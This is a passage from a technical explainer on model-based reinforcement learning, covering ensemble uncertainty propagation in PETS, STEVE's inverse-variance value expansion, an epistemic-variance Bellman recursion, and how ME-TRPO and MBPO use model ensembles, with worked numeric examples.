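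Suppose the whole ensemble were retrained many times on new data, and a single member's estimate had a variance of 2 across retrainings. The average of five members would have a variance of 0.4 if their errors were independent, or 1.2 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5 between members. The 20 particles would still have a variance of 2.1 under TS-infinity. That variance measures the spread of outcomes the ensemble predicts, while the variance of the average measures how much the planner's score would change from one retraining to the next.

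A less variable score makes model exploitation harder. In the earlier example of 1,000 force sequences, each truly worth 5 and each estimated with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate was about 8.2. Averaging five members with independent errors lowers the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest estimate to about 6.4. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate is about 7.5, which is still 50% above the true value.

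When the return is a linear function of the state, the spread of the particles doesn't affect the score, and mean propagation, TS1 and TS-infinity all give 10. The spread matters when the reward is curved. Suppose the only reward comes at the end and equals exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from a target at 10. The reward is 1 at the target, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.14 at a distance of 2. Mean propagation predicts a reward of 1.00, TS1 predicts 0.88, and TS-infinity predicts 0.49. If another plan were certain to earn 0.7, only a planner using TS-infinity would choose it.

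The spread can also make an uncertain plan look better. If the target is at 12, mean propagation gives a predicted reward of 0.14, because it predicts that the point will stop 2 short. TS-infinity gives 0.35, because one member predicts that the point will stop on the target and another that it will stop only 1 short. Averaging over particles therefore discourages a plan that will probably succeed and encourages one that will probably fail. Encouraging doubtful plans may be useful early in training, when trying one reveals which member was right.

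A planner can also use the same particles to avoid bad outcomes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, train a PETS ensemble in many versions of an environment, then move it to an unfamiliar version where failure is dangerous. There the planner scores each plan using only the worse half of its particles. In the random walk, with the final position as the return, this lowers the score from 10 to about 9.6 under TS1 and to about 8.7 under TS-infinity, so the choice of propagation matters even though the reward is linear.

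Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, along with a variant that penalises the predicted probability of a catastrophe, on a wider car, a longer cart-pole, a half-cheetah with a disabled joint, and a robotic hand handling larger balls. The approach earned higher rewards with fewer catastrophic failures than the other methods they tried.

### The PETS experiments

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks. The simplest was cart-pole, with four state variables and one action variable. In two others, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target or push an object. Each of these had 14 state variables and seven action variables. The fourth task, half-cheetah, had 17 state variables and six action variables. Five ensemble members and 20 particles were enough in every experiment.

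PETS reached the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on all four tasks in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it used 125 times fewer samples than PPO. A planner that used a Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better than PETS on cart-pole, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, and it was infeasible on the larger tasks. The learning curves show the highest reward seen so far, averaged over ten runs, so they don't show whether performance later fell.

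Of the four kinds of dynamics model, ensembles with a variance output did best overall and single networks without one did worst. A single network with a variance output did better than an ensemble without one, which suggests that the learned variance contributed more than the disagreement between ensemble members. One possible reason is that the loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so with little data the network is pushed less to fit erratic transitions exactly.

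*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) lists the scores from the PETS experiments for ensembles with and without a variance output. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

| Task | Variance output | Mean propagation | Moment matching | Trajectory sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | no | 179 | 177 | 181 |
| Cart-pole | yes | 180 | 181 | 183 |
| Arm, pushing | no | −95 | −97 | −93 |
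| Arm, pushing | yes | −48 | −46 | −46 |
| Arm, reaching | no | −93 | −94 | −96 |
| Arm, reaching | yes | −44 | −45 | −43 |
| Half-cheetah | no | 3,800 | 190 | 3,950 |
| Half-cheetah | yes | 5,700 | 200 | 7,100 |

Chua and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters more than the propagation method, which seemed to offer only minor improvements. This clearly holds on the two arm tasks, where adding a variance output halved the cost, while changing the propagation method moved the score by only a few points. On cart-pole, neither choice changed the score by more than 4 points. On the half-cheetah, though, trajectory sampling scored 25% more than mean propagation when the members had a variance output, and moment matching failed almost completely.

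The paper doesn't explain that failure. One possibility is that drawing fresh particles from a fitted Gaussian creates impossible body positions, such as one particle's leg angle combined with another's height above the ground. The model would then have to make predictions far from its training data.

Propagating uncertainty was also more important when the environment was noisy. Chua and colleagues added noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. Ensembles that output a variance performed better and more consistently than those that did not. On cart-pole with 10% noise, ensembles generally also had to propagate uncertainty through the rollout to perform consistently.

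*Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021) did not find the same advantage for ensembles. On difficult simulated walking tasks, replacing a single network that had no variance output with a PETS-style ensemble of one, three or five members did not significantly change the results.

Two differences may explain why. The single network trained on its errors over several steps, which directly discourages the compounding errors that make one-step models unreliable, whereas the ensemble trained on one-step predictions. The total computation for planning was also fixed, so a larger ensemble could not use more. The single network that came last in the PETS comparison had neither advantage, so the PETS ranking may show only that an ensemble helps when each network learns from one-step errors.

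### Are the predicted ranges the right width?

A high reward doesn't prove that the imagined distribution is accurate, since a planner can succeed with a poor estimate of its uncertainty. Shahid and Fleming measured the accuracy directly by training ensembles on five simulated systems, including a predator–prey model and the chaotic Lorenz equations, at three levels of measurement noise. They ran the ensembles forward for 300 to 400 steps and checked how often the true state fell inside the predicted ranges. A 90% range should contain the true state 90% of the time. Their calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between the expected and observed fractions over nine ranges from 10% to 90%.

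Trajectory sampling had an average calibration error of 0.075, compared with 0.21 for mean propagation and 0.68 for moment matching. It also gave the widest ranges in all 15 settings. Moment matching gave the narrowest in 11 of them and was usually overconfident.

The random walk helps explain these results. Shahid and Fleming kept each particle with one member throughout, as in TS-infinity, so a member's error could accumulate. Their version of mean propagation followed each member's own mean, whereas the PETS version follows the ensemble average. In the random walk, their version would give final positions of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which include almost all the effect of disagreement but none of the accumulated noise. Moment matching mixes the members at every step, which cancels most of the disagreement. It gave wider ranges than mean propagation in four settings, three of which had the highest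 noise level, where noise matters more than disagreement.

The comparison did not include TS1, but TS1 cancels disagreement in the same way as moment matching, so its ranges would probably have been too narrow as well. Keeping the member fixed can also give ranges that are too wide. On the predator–prey system with the least noise, mean propagation had narrower ranges than trajectory sampling and a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.22 for trajectory sampling. Shahid and Fleming tuned the number of members separately for each method, and trajectory sampling usually needed only three or four.

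### How far ahead should the planner look?

A planner with a short horizon misses later rewards, while one with a long horizon relies on predictions that may be badly wrong. Chua and colleagues varied the horizon on the half-cheetah task and found that planners using trajectory sampling tolerated longer-than-necessary horizons, but planners that ignored uncertainty performed poorly with horizons that were too long.

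They attribute this to the particles spreading apart. With the same curved reward and no spread, a plan whose particles centre on the target scores 1.00 and a plan whose particles centre 1 away from it scores 0.61, a difference of 0.39. If the particles follow a Gaussian with a variance of 1, the difference falls to 0.16, and with a variance of 10 it falls to 0.01. Distant steps then barely affect the choice between plans, so the planner in effect chooses based on the nearer steps, which it can predict. Mean propagation keeps the full difference of 0.39 however far ahead the step is, even if the predicted position is meaningless.

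This protection depends on how quickly the particles separate. In the random walk, the variance takes about 22 steps to reach 10 under TS-infinity and more than 300 under TS1. In an unstable system such as an upright pendulum, the particles would separate much faster under either version, because small differences between them grow.

More recent planners also tend to look only a short distance ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a cross-entropy planner in a learned world model without changing the trained weights. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, only cart-pole still scored higher than at the usual horizon of 6, and the other three tasks scored between 8.8% and 85.8% lower. The longer horizon also made planning 3.2 to 4.6 times slower.

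## How is ensemble variance used in value estimates?

A planner such as PETS adds up predicted rewards until its horizon and ignores later ones. An agent that has also learned a Q-function can use it to estimate those later rewards, so a rollout of a few steps is enough. Both the model and the Q-function contain errors, so the agent has to choose when to switch from one to the other. STEVE (stochastic ensemble value expansion, 2018) bases this choice on how much an ensemble's estimates vary at each rollout length.

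### Value expansion with a fixed horizon

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that STEVE extends. Value expansion starts from a recorded transition, like the ordinary value target r + γQ(s′, a′), but runs the policy in the dynamics model for H steps from s′ before it consults the Q-function:

T_H = r + γr₁ + … + γᴴr_H + γᴴ⁺¹Q(s_H, a_H)

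Here r₁ to r_H are the imagined rewards, and s_H is the last imagined state. With H = 0, the formula gives the ordinary target. In the earlier cart example, the ordinary target was 0.2 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.7. If two model steps predict rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 and lead to a state with a Q-value of 5.8, the expanded target is 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.324 + 4.228 = 5.02. An error of 1 in the Q-value would shift the ordinary target by 0.9 and the expanded target by 0.73.

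If the model is accurate for H steps, and the Q-function is as accurate on imagined states as on recorded ones, the mean squared error of the value estimate shrinks by a factor of γ²ᴴ. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.53 for three steps and 0.12 for ten. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, it is only 0.94 and 0.82. Feinberg and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for model error:

error of the expanded estimate ≤ c₁²ε² + (1 + c₂ε) γ²ᴴ × (error of the Q-function on imagined states)

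Both errors are mean squared errors. The term ε bounds the model's state error at any step of the rollout, and c₁ and c₂ depend on how sharply rewards and values change with the state. A longer rollout shrinks γ²ᴴ but usually raises ε.

The Q-function can be very inaccurate on imagined states, because it is normally trained only on recorded states, which older policies produced. Feinberg and colleagues therefore train it on the imagined states as well. In a three-step rollout, the recorded state's target uses three model steps, the first imagined state's target uses two, and the second's uses one. They tested this on the half-cheetah, using the simulator itself as the model. With the extra training, longer rollouts kept helping, though by less each time. Without it, performance got worse beyond a certain rollout length, even though the model made no errors.

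Feinberg and colleagues used learned models with a horizon of H = 10 for the half-cheetah and a swimming robot, but cut it to 3 for a two-legged walker because the same kind of network predicted its motion too poorly. The improvement over DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the model-free algorithm they started from, was smaller on the walker. Finding the right H takes trial runs on each new task, which use up some of the interaction that the model was supposed to save. A fixed H also stays the same whether the walker's foot is swinging freely or about to hit the ground, and throughout training, although the model improves as data accumulate.

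### STEVE's weighted average

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) presents STEVE, which averages value targets from different rollout horizons instead of choosing one horizon. A rollout of H steps contains all the shorter rollouts, so it yields H + 1 candidate targets, T₀ to T_H, with little extra computation. STEVE gives more weight to the candidates that vary less across its ensembles.

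It keeps M dynamics models, N reward models and L Q-functions, and calculates each target as follows:

1. Each of the M dynamics models runs the policy for H steps from s′. A model follows its own predictions throughout, as in TS-infinity, but it outputs a single next state and no variance.
2. For each rollout length i, every combination of a dynamics model, a reward model and a Q-function gives one value of Tᵢ. This makes M × N × L values, or 64 in the experiments, where each ensemble had four members.
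3. STEVE calculates the mean and variance of the 64 values at each length, and combines the means with weights proportional to one over the variance.

T₀ uses no dynamics or reward model, so its variance comes only from differences among the four Q-functions and reflects uncertainty about the Q-function. The variance of the longer candidates also includes uncertainty about the dynamics and rewards. The ensemble members start from different random weights and train on separately drawn batches from one shared store of transitions. This is looser than the bootstrap in PETS, where each member has its own fixed resample of the data.

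The weights come from minimising the expected squared distance between the weighted average and the true value Q:

E[(Σ wᵢTᵢ − Q)²] = bias² + variance of Σ wᵢTᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Buckman and colleagues made two simplifications to turn this into a usable formula. They found no reliable way to estimate the bias, so they dropped it, although an error shared by all the members does not affect their variance. They also treated the candidates as independent, which removes the covariances and leaves Σ wᵢ²vᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of candidate i. Moving a little weight from candidate j to candidate i changes this sum in proportion to wᵢvᵢ − wⱼvⱼ. At the minimum this difference is zero for every pair, so each weight is proportional to 1/vᵢ. The variance of the combined target is then 1/Σ(1/vᵢ).

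Suppose three candidates have means of 10, 12 and 13 and variances of 4, 1 and 2. The inverse variances are 0.25, 1 and 0.5, which sum to 1.75, so the weights are 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. The combined target is (10 + 48 + 26)/7 = 12, and its variance is 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57, which is lower than that of any single candidate.

### What happens when the candidates are correlated

In practice the candidates are far from independent. For a given set of members, T₂ and T₃ share their first two imagined rewards and end with the same Q-function, so a model that overestimates one of those rewards raises both. The table shows how the three candidates in the example combine if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

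| Weighting | Weights | Target | Variance if independent | Variance if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single candidate | 0, 1, 0 | 12.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11.7 | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Inverse variance | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 12.0 | 0.57 | 1.39 |
| Best for correlation 0.8 | −0.36, 1.28, 0.08 | 12.8 | 2.15 | 0.80 |

When the candidates are correlated, inverse-variance weighting gives a variance of 1.39, which is lower than with equal weights but higher than with the second candidate alone. Weights that account for the correlation reduce the variance to 0.80 by giving the first candidate a negative weight. The first candidate tends to err in the same direction as the second and about twice as far, so subtracting some of it cancels part of their shared error. If negative weights are not allowed, the variance is lowest with all the weight on the second candidate.

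Correcting for covariance should therefore help in theory, but the optimal weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If the true correlation were zero, the weights in the last row would give a variance of 2.15, almost four times that of inverse-variance weighting. The covariances also have to be estimated from 64 values that share only 12 networks.

Buckman and colleagues give two different accounts of the effect of including the covariances. According to a footnote, leaving them out saved a lot of computation and made performance slightly worse. In the ablation experiments, however, the version with covariances was among the variants that started fast and then fell behind the model-free baseline. They ran each ablation only twice, so the experiments don't settle whether including the covariances helps.

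### Experiments with STEVE

The simplest test was a chain of 101 states with a single action, which moves the agent to the next state. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100, so each state's value is 1 higher than the previous state's. Ordinary learning carries value information back one state per update, while a rollout carries it back several. With a perfect model, value expansion and STEVE both learned the values from a fifth of the samples that ordinary learning needed. Buckman and colleagues then made the model jump to a random state 10% of the time. Value expansion with a fixed horizon diverged, but STEVE still reached the correct values with half as many samples as ordinary learning.

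STEVE was built on DDPG and tested on simulated robots, with four runs of each experiment. It matched or beat DDPG and fixed-horizon value expansion on every task. On the four hardest tasks, three of which involved humanoid robots, it was the only algorithm tested that learned much within 5 million frames. These comparisons date from 2018. *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) found that STEVE trailed two newer model-free algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, on a hopping robot and a two-legged walker.

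The ablations tested whether STEVE's improvement came from its weights or only from the extra networks. One variant weighted all the candidates equally. Two others used TD(λ), an older scheme that multiplies the weight by a constant λ for each additional step, with λ set to 0.25 or 0.75. TD(λ) is equivalent to inverse-variance weighting if the variance grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step, which means quadrupling when λ = 0.25. A fourth variant used ensembles but kept the fixed horizon. All four learned quickly at first but were then overtaken by DDPG, while STEVE learned faster than DDPG and reached higher final performance. This supports the idea that the weights have to depend on the state, though again there were only two runs per variant.

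Buckman and colleagues also recorded the total weight on candidates with at least one model step. This weight stayed around 50% on most tasks. On the simplest task, a swimming robot with 8 observed variables, it declined gradually as the Q-function improved. On Humanoid, which has 376 observed variables, it fell to almost zero soon after training began.

STEVE is designed to fall back on real data when the model is poor, but this does not explain its gain on Humanoid. With almost no weight on the model, the target is close to the average of four Q-functions' ordinary targets. Averaging Q-functions reduces variance and may by itself help an algorithm such as DDPG, which tends to overestimate values. Buckman and colleagues report later evidence that STEVE may reduce this overestimation. However, they also found that longer rollouts made STEVE more sample-efficient on Humanoid, which would be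 surprising if the model contributed nothing. None of the variants they name keeps the four Q-functions but removes the model, a comparison that would separate the effect of averaging from that of the model.

### Noisy environments and perfect models

STEVE's dynamics models each predict a single next state, which causes errors when the environment is noisy. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a point on a line that moves one unit left or right at each step and earns a reward when it gets more than five units from the start. Without noise, the true value of the starting point was about 430, and all the methods converged to it. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every move lowered the true value to about 380. All the methods then overestimated it, value expansion and STEVE by more than DDPG. A deterministic model learns the average next state, which is the same with or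 without noise, so it leads to the same value in both cases. Every ensemble member makes this mistake, so the ensemble's variance does not reflect it.

Zhou and colleagues replaced STEVE's ensemble members with probabilistic ones, as in PETS, and sampled from them during the rollout. They also subtracted α times its standard deviation from each candidate value estimate before combining the candidates with inverse-variance weights. On the hopping robot, the probabilistic members alone beat STEVE. With α fixed at 2, performance was stable but low because the agent explored too little, so they let α grow as the model's predictions improved. The resulting algorithm took 24% longer to train than STEVE.

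Value expansion itself limits how much better weights or better models can help. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, measured this limit by giving Soft Actor-Critic a perfect model, the simulator, on five simulated control tasks with nine runs each. When rollouts were used to improve the value targets, extending them beyond five steps rarely made a noticeable difference. The gain in final performance peaked at around 20%, and a learned ensemble often did about as well as the simulator. When rollouts were used to improve the policy directly, long ones could do harm even with a perfect model.

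Retrace, a model-free method, also performed comparably. It builds multi-step targets from recorded trajectories and gives less weight to steps where the current policy would have been unlikely to take the recorded action. This adds almost no computation.

Palenicek and colleagues conclude that something other than model accuracy limits value expansion. The factor γ²ᴴ may partly explain this, since with γ = 0.99 even five perfect model steps remove only about 10% of the Q-function's squared error from a target. Their experiments don't directly test STEVE's weighting, which depends on uncertainty in both the Q-function and the model, because a perfect model removes only the model uncertainty. The conclusion also applies only to value expansion, since a perfect model would give Dyna-style methods such as MBPO unlimited data.

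### A Bellman equation for the variance of values

STEVE measures how much a target varies after a few imagined steps and relies on the differences between Q-functions to capture uncertainty about everything later. A more principled approach is to estimate how much a state's value varies across all the environments that fit the data. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives a recursion for this variance, similar to the Bellman equation for Q-functions.

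The ordinary recursion, the Bellman equation, says that the value of a state is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Let U(s) be the variance of the value of state s across the plausible environments, such as the members of a dynamics ensemble. Under a fixed policy, it satisfies

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ²E[U(s′)]

The expectation is over next states under the average of all the plausible environments. The local term u(s) is the uncertainty that the next step adds:

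u(s) = (variance of the average value at s′, under the average environment) − (variance of the value at s′ within each environment, averaged over environments)

The subtracted part is randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which environment was the real one. What is left is epistemic.

A small chain reproduces the numbers in an example from Luis and colleagues. From state A, the agent reaches state B with probability 0.6 or 0.7, depending on which environment is real. Otherwise the episode ends with no reward. The value of B is 40 or 50, also depending on the environment. The four combinations are equally likely, and there is no discounting. The value of A is therefore 24, 30, 28 or 35, with a variance of 15.7.

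The recursion gives the same answer. B has a variance of 25, and the agent reaches it with an average probability of 0.65, so it contributes 0.65 × 25 = 16.25. The local term is 460.7 − 461.3, or about −0.6, which brings the total to 15.7. The negative local term corrects an overcount. If the value of B is wrong by 5, the value of A is wrong by only about 0.65 × 5, so B's variance should be multiplied by 0.65², but the recursion multiplies it by only 0.65. An earlier version of the recursion used a local term that can never be negative. In this example that term is about 5.1, so the estimated variance is 21.3, which is 36% too high.

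The proof requires that the environment never returns to the same state within an episode and that learning about one state gives no information about another. Adding a time step to the state satisfies the first condition, but neural networks violate the second because they generalise between states. Luis and colleagues therefore set negative local terms to zero when they use neural networks. If the assumptions hold, the resulting estimate lies between the exact variance and the earlier upper bound. Each ensemble member generates its own rollouts and trains its own Q-function, and another network learns U. The policy maximises the average Q-value plus a multiple of √U, so the agent tries actions whose value is uncertain.

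The variance across the members' Q-functions would estimate the same quantity without a recursion if each Q-function were exact. When Luis and colleagues tested this simpler approach, it usually gave larger estimates and made the agent explore too much. The recursion also worked better with small ensembles. On a grid where the agent finds a reward only by moving right at every step, despite a small penalty for doing so, the recursion led to faster learning than the simple variance or the earlier upper bound, and it scaled best as the grid grew.

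The gains were smaller on continuous tasks. The recursion brought some improvement on a pendulum with rewards only near the top and on three simulated walking tasks, with ten runs each. Averaging the members' Q-functions without an uncertainty bonus was already a strong baseline, and Luis and colleagues say these results do not support broad claims.

STEVE uses variance to decide which of several estimates of the same value to trust, and does not pass it to the policy. The recursion instead accumulates variance from every uncertain step ahead, and the total can change what the agent does. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) extends the recursion so that a single parameter makes the policy seek uncertain values when exploring or avoid them when learning from a fixed dataset. It also identifies problems with applying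 the exact recursion directly to neural networks, and replaces it with an approximation that is easier to implement and needs less computation.

### Averaging over models and depths in a 2026 planner

Planning algorithms have since started using value estimates of this kind again. TD-MPC algorithms plan a few steps ahead with a latent model and add a learned value at the end of the rollout. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) starts from one of these algorithms, BMPC, which uses one dynamics network and plans three steps ahead. It makes three main changes to how BMPC estimates returns.

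Four dynamics networks, called heads, share one encoder. The heads start from different random weights and train on the same data, without bootstrapping. The planner rolls each action sequence through each head separately, as in TS-infinity, and ends each rollout with a value estimate from each of two value networks. It averages the eight estimates.

In TD-MPC models, the reward and value networks train on the states that the dynamics head predicts, so they learn to compensate for its errors. With four heads, they have to be accurate on four predictions with different errors. In *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis on the same method, Evers (2026) suggests informally that this makes the networks depend less on any one head's pattern of errors.

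The planner also looks six steps ahead and takes an unweighted average of the return estimates from all six depths. The estimate at depth k is the return from taking the first k planned actions and then following the agent's policy. The first planned reward therefore counts in all six estimates and the sixth in only one, which favours plans that earn high rewards early.

Equal weights were among the variants that failed in STEVE's ablations, but STEVE and a planner average different things. STEVE rolls out the policy's actions, so every horizon gives an estimate of the same value, and any difference between the estimates is error. A planner chooses actions to improve on the policy, so a deeper estimate can be higher because the plan is better. Suppose the estimate is 10 with a variance of 1 at depth 1, and 14 with a variance of 4 at depth 6. Inverse-variance weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give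 10.8, which includes little of the gain from the last five planned actions.

Evers makes this argument against choosing a planning depth by variance alone, and proposes choosing the depth weights and the actions together to maximise the estimated return minus a penalty for its uncertainty. Like STEVE, the proposal ignores correlations between depths. Evers has tried it on only one state of one task, where the weights shifted from shallow to deep estimates as the planner refined its plan.

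The third change is a penalty for disagreement. BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner and regularly replans from stored states to keep the imitation targets fresh. The agent never carries out these new plans, so real experience cannot correct them. Evers and colleagues subtract from each plan's score ten times the estimated standard error of its average return. They calculate the standard error as if the eight return estimates were independent, but acknowledge that this makes it too small because the estimates share four dynamics heads and two value networks. The penalty equals about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the eight estimates. It helped only on tasks where an episode can end early, such as when a humanoid falls over, so they use it only on those tasks.

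In tests on 14 humanoid tasks and 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, the complete algorithm matched BMPC's final average performance after 57% fewer environment steps. Training took about the same time, 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions compared with 45 for BMPC, because the planner tries an eighth as many action sequences when it replans from stored states.

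The comparison with BMPC includes several practical changes, so it doesn't isolate the ensemble's effect. A separate experiment on five tasks added only the dynamics heads to BMPC. The area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score, rose by 10% with two heads, 22% with four and 33% with eight. On the same tasks, all the changes except the penalty raised it by 56% when combined.

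The evidence for the individual components is less consistent than these figures suggest. Evers's thesis first reports no statistically clear gain from either the ensemble or averaging over depths alone, in tests on four tasks with six runs each. An appendix reanalyses these tests using the area under the curve and finds a significant gain from the ensemble, with larger gains for more heads, and a weaker gain from averaging over depths.

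Evers and colleagues tested more directly how the ensemble helps. They planned from 512 stored states on each of four tasks, once using a single dynamics head and value network and once using the average of all of them, then carried out the planned actions in the simulator. Plans that maximised the single estimate had very high predicted returns but often did worse in the simulator than the policy's own action. Plans that maximised the average had a smaller predicted advantage over the policy, and their advantage in the simulator was closer to the prediction. Averaging should reduce model exploitation in this way even if the variance between heads does not accurately measure error.

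## Why does MBPO need an ensemble whose disagreement it never measures?

Evers and colleagues' planner penalises disagreement on some tasks, but MBPO (model-based policy optimization, 2019) does not measure it. MBPO trains seven probabilistic networks and picks one at random to predict each imagined step, but it learns worse with a single network. One explanation is that a policy can't exploit one network's errors if the next prediction will probably come from another. A competing explanation is that switching between networks adds noise to the training data, which smooths the Q-function and makes it less sensitive to model errors.

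### Training one policy in many models

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained a policy across several models to keep it from overfitting any one of them. They first tried a single network and found that learning was highly unstable on the harder simulated robots. On a swimming robot, the network's predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as regularisation and validation data, were not enough, because they make a network reliable on states like those in its training data, while policy training steers the robot towards states that the data barely cover.

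ME-TRPO trains several networks on the same real transitions. The networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and each predicts a single next state without a variance. During a rollout, ME-TRPO picks a random network at every step. It improves the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization, a model-free algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. After every five updates, it runs the policy in each network separately, and it keeps training while the policy improves in more than 70% of them (at least four out of five). When progress stalls, it collects 3,000 more real steps (6,000 for a humanoid) and repeats the process. ME-TRPO therefore compares its networks, but only by the returns they predict.

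Suppose the cart's pendulum starts upright and earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays up. One of five members wrongly predicts that it stays up without pushing, and the other four correctly predict that it falls at once and earns nothing more. Over 25 steps, a policy that stops pushing earns 1 in reality and 25 under the faulty member. If each rollout keeps one randomly chosen member, the average return is (25 + 4 × 1)/5 = 5.8. If the algorithm redraws the member at every step, the pendulum has only a one in five chance of staying up each time, and the average is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25. Redrawing removes almost all of the false reward, as long as the members don't share the mistake. If all five made it, the average would be 25 either way.

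Kurutach and colleagues' experiments agree with this example. With five models, redrawing the model at every step was the most robust rule across tasks. Keeping one model for a whole episode could let the policy overfit one or more of them. Using the mean or median prediction didn't prevent overfitting either, and on the half-cheetah the real return fell late in training. Trajectory sampling with a fixed member gave a more accurate spread of outcomes in the earlier random walk, but a policy trained with many updates apparently benefits more from a model it cannot learn to exploit.

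ME-TRPO's performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. On six tasks, it matched model-free algorithms with about 100 times less data. However, the tasks lasted only 100 or 200 steps, and training on Ant took about 110 hours, most of it spent on the ensemble.

### How MBPO uses its members

ME-TRPO runs whole episodes in the model, so a longer task needs a longer rollout. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separate the two with branched rollouts, which start from real states in memory and last only a few steps. A task of 1,000 steps then needs no 1,000-step rollout, because the stored states already come from every stage of it. MBPO works as follows:

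1. It trains seven probabilistic networks on bootstrap resamples of all the real transitions collected so far. Each network predicts a Gaussian over the next state and reward.
2. It takes one real action with the current policy and stores the result.
3. It picks 400 stored real states at random and runs the current policy from each for k imagined steps. At each step, it draws one network at random and samples the next state and reward from that network's Gaussian.
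4. It adds the imagined transitions to a second dataset.
5. It updates the policy and Q-functions 20 to 40 times with Soft Actor-Critic, almost entirely on imagined data, and returns to step 2. By default, it retrains the networks after every 250 real steps.

With k = 15, each real step produces 6,000 imagined ones. MBPO can therefore make many more updates per real step than a model-free algorithm usually can before it overfits.

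MBPO averages the members' predictions only indirectly, through its Q-function. Training moves each Q-value towards many targets computed from different members' next states, and the squared-error loss is lowest at their mean. In the pendulum example with γ = 0.99, a single faulty model would give the upright pendulum a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for a policy that never pushes. If one of seven members has the fault, the value solves v = 1 + 0.99 × v/7, which gives 1.16, close to the true value of 1. The averaging works even when k = 1 and a rollout contains a single draw, because the Q-function links one imagined step to the next.

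### The bound on branch length

Janner and colleagues derived a bound to ask how long a branch should be. It uses two errors, both measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The policy shift ε_π is the largest distance, in any state, between the current policy and the older one that collected the data. The model error ε_m is the distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the states the current policy visits at a given time step, and taken at the worst step. For branches of k steps, with rewards of at most r_max:

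J_real(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − C

C = 2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

J_branch is the return of an agent that follows the old policy in the real environment until the branch, then the current policy in the model for k steps. The proof compares it with the return of an agent that switches policies at the same point but stays in the real environment. The first two terms of C account for the error from starting in states that an outdated policy visited, and the third accounts for the error from relying on the model during the branch.

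The first two terms add up to γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, this gives

C = 2r_max (1,000 × 0.99ᵏ + 100kε_m)

Lengthening the branch from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first part by 10 × 0.99ᵏ and raises the second by 100ε_m. The extra step is worth taking while 0.1 × 0.99ᵏ > ε_m, or in general while γᵏε_π > ε_m.

| Model error ε_m | Best k | C at the best k |
|---|---|---|
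| 0.10 | 0 or 1 | 2,000 r_max |
| 0.09 | 11 | 1,989 r_max |
| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 r_max |
| 0.01 | 230 | 658 r_max |

Without the model (k = 0), C is 2,000 r_max in every row. Halving the model error from 0.10 to 0.05 changes the recommendation from barely using the model to rollouts of about 70 steps.

None of these values guarantees anything, so the bound is better read as showing the direction of the trade-off. With rewards between 0 and r_max, no two returns can differ by more than 100 r_max, so even a C of 658 r_max allows every possible outcome. Jiang's objection to total variation distance also applies, because that distance can be large even for tiny errors when the dynamics are almost deterministic. If the true next state varies with Gaussian noise and the model predicts the noise distribution exactly, a distance of 0.05 requires the predicted mean to lie within about an eighth of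 a standard deviation of the true one.

ε_m is the model's error under the current policy, but the model was trained on data from older policies. Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst case, replacing ε_m with the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds γᵏε_π, so the best k is 0. They then trained models on one policy's data and measured the error as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data. They replaced the factor of 2 with the measured rate of growth. If the error on the old data were 0.03 and the rate were 0.2, a policy shift of 0.1 would give 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the best k would be 69.

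In practice, "When to Trust Your Model" sets the rollout length k by hand for each task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, k rises from 1 to 15 between 20,000 and 100,000 real steps. On Ant and the humanoid it rises to 25, and on the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker it stays at 1. At any given point in training, k is the same for every state. Later algorithms try to improve on this with adaptive rollout lengths.

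### What the experiments found

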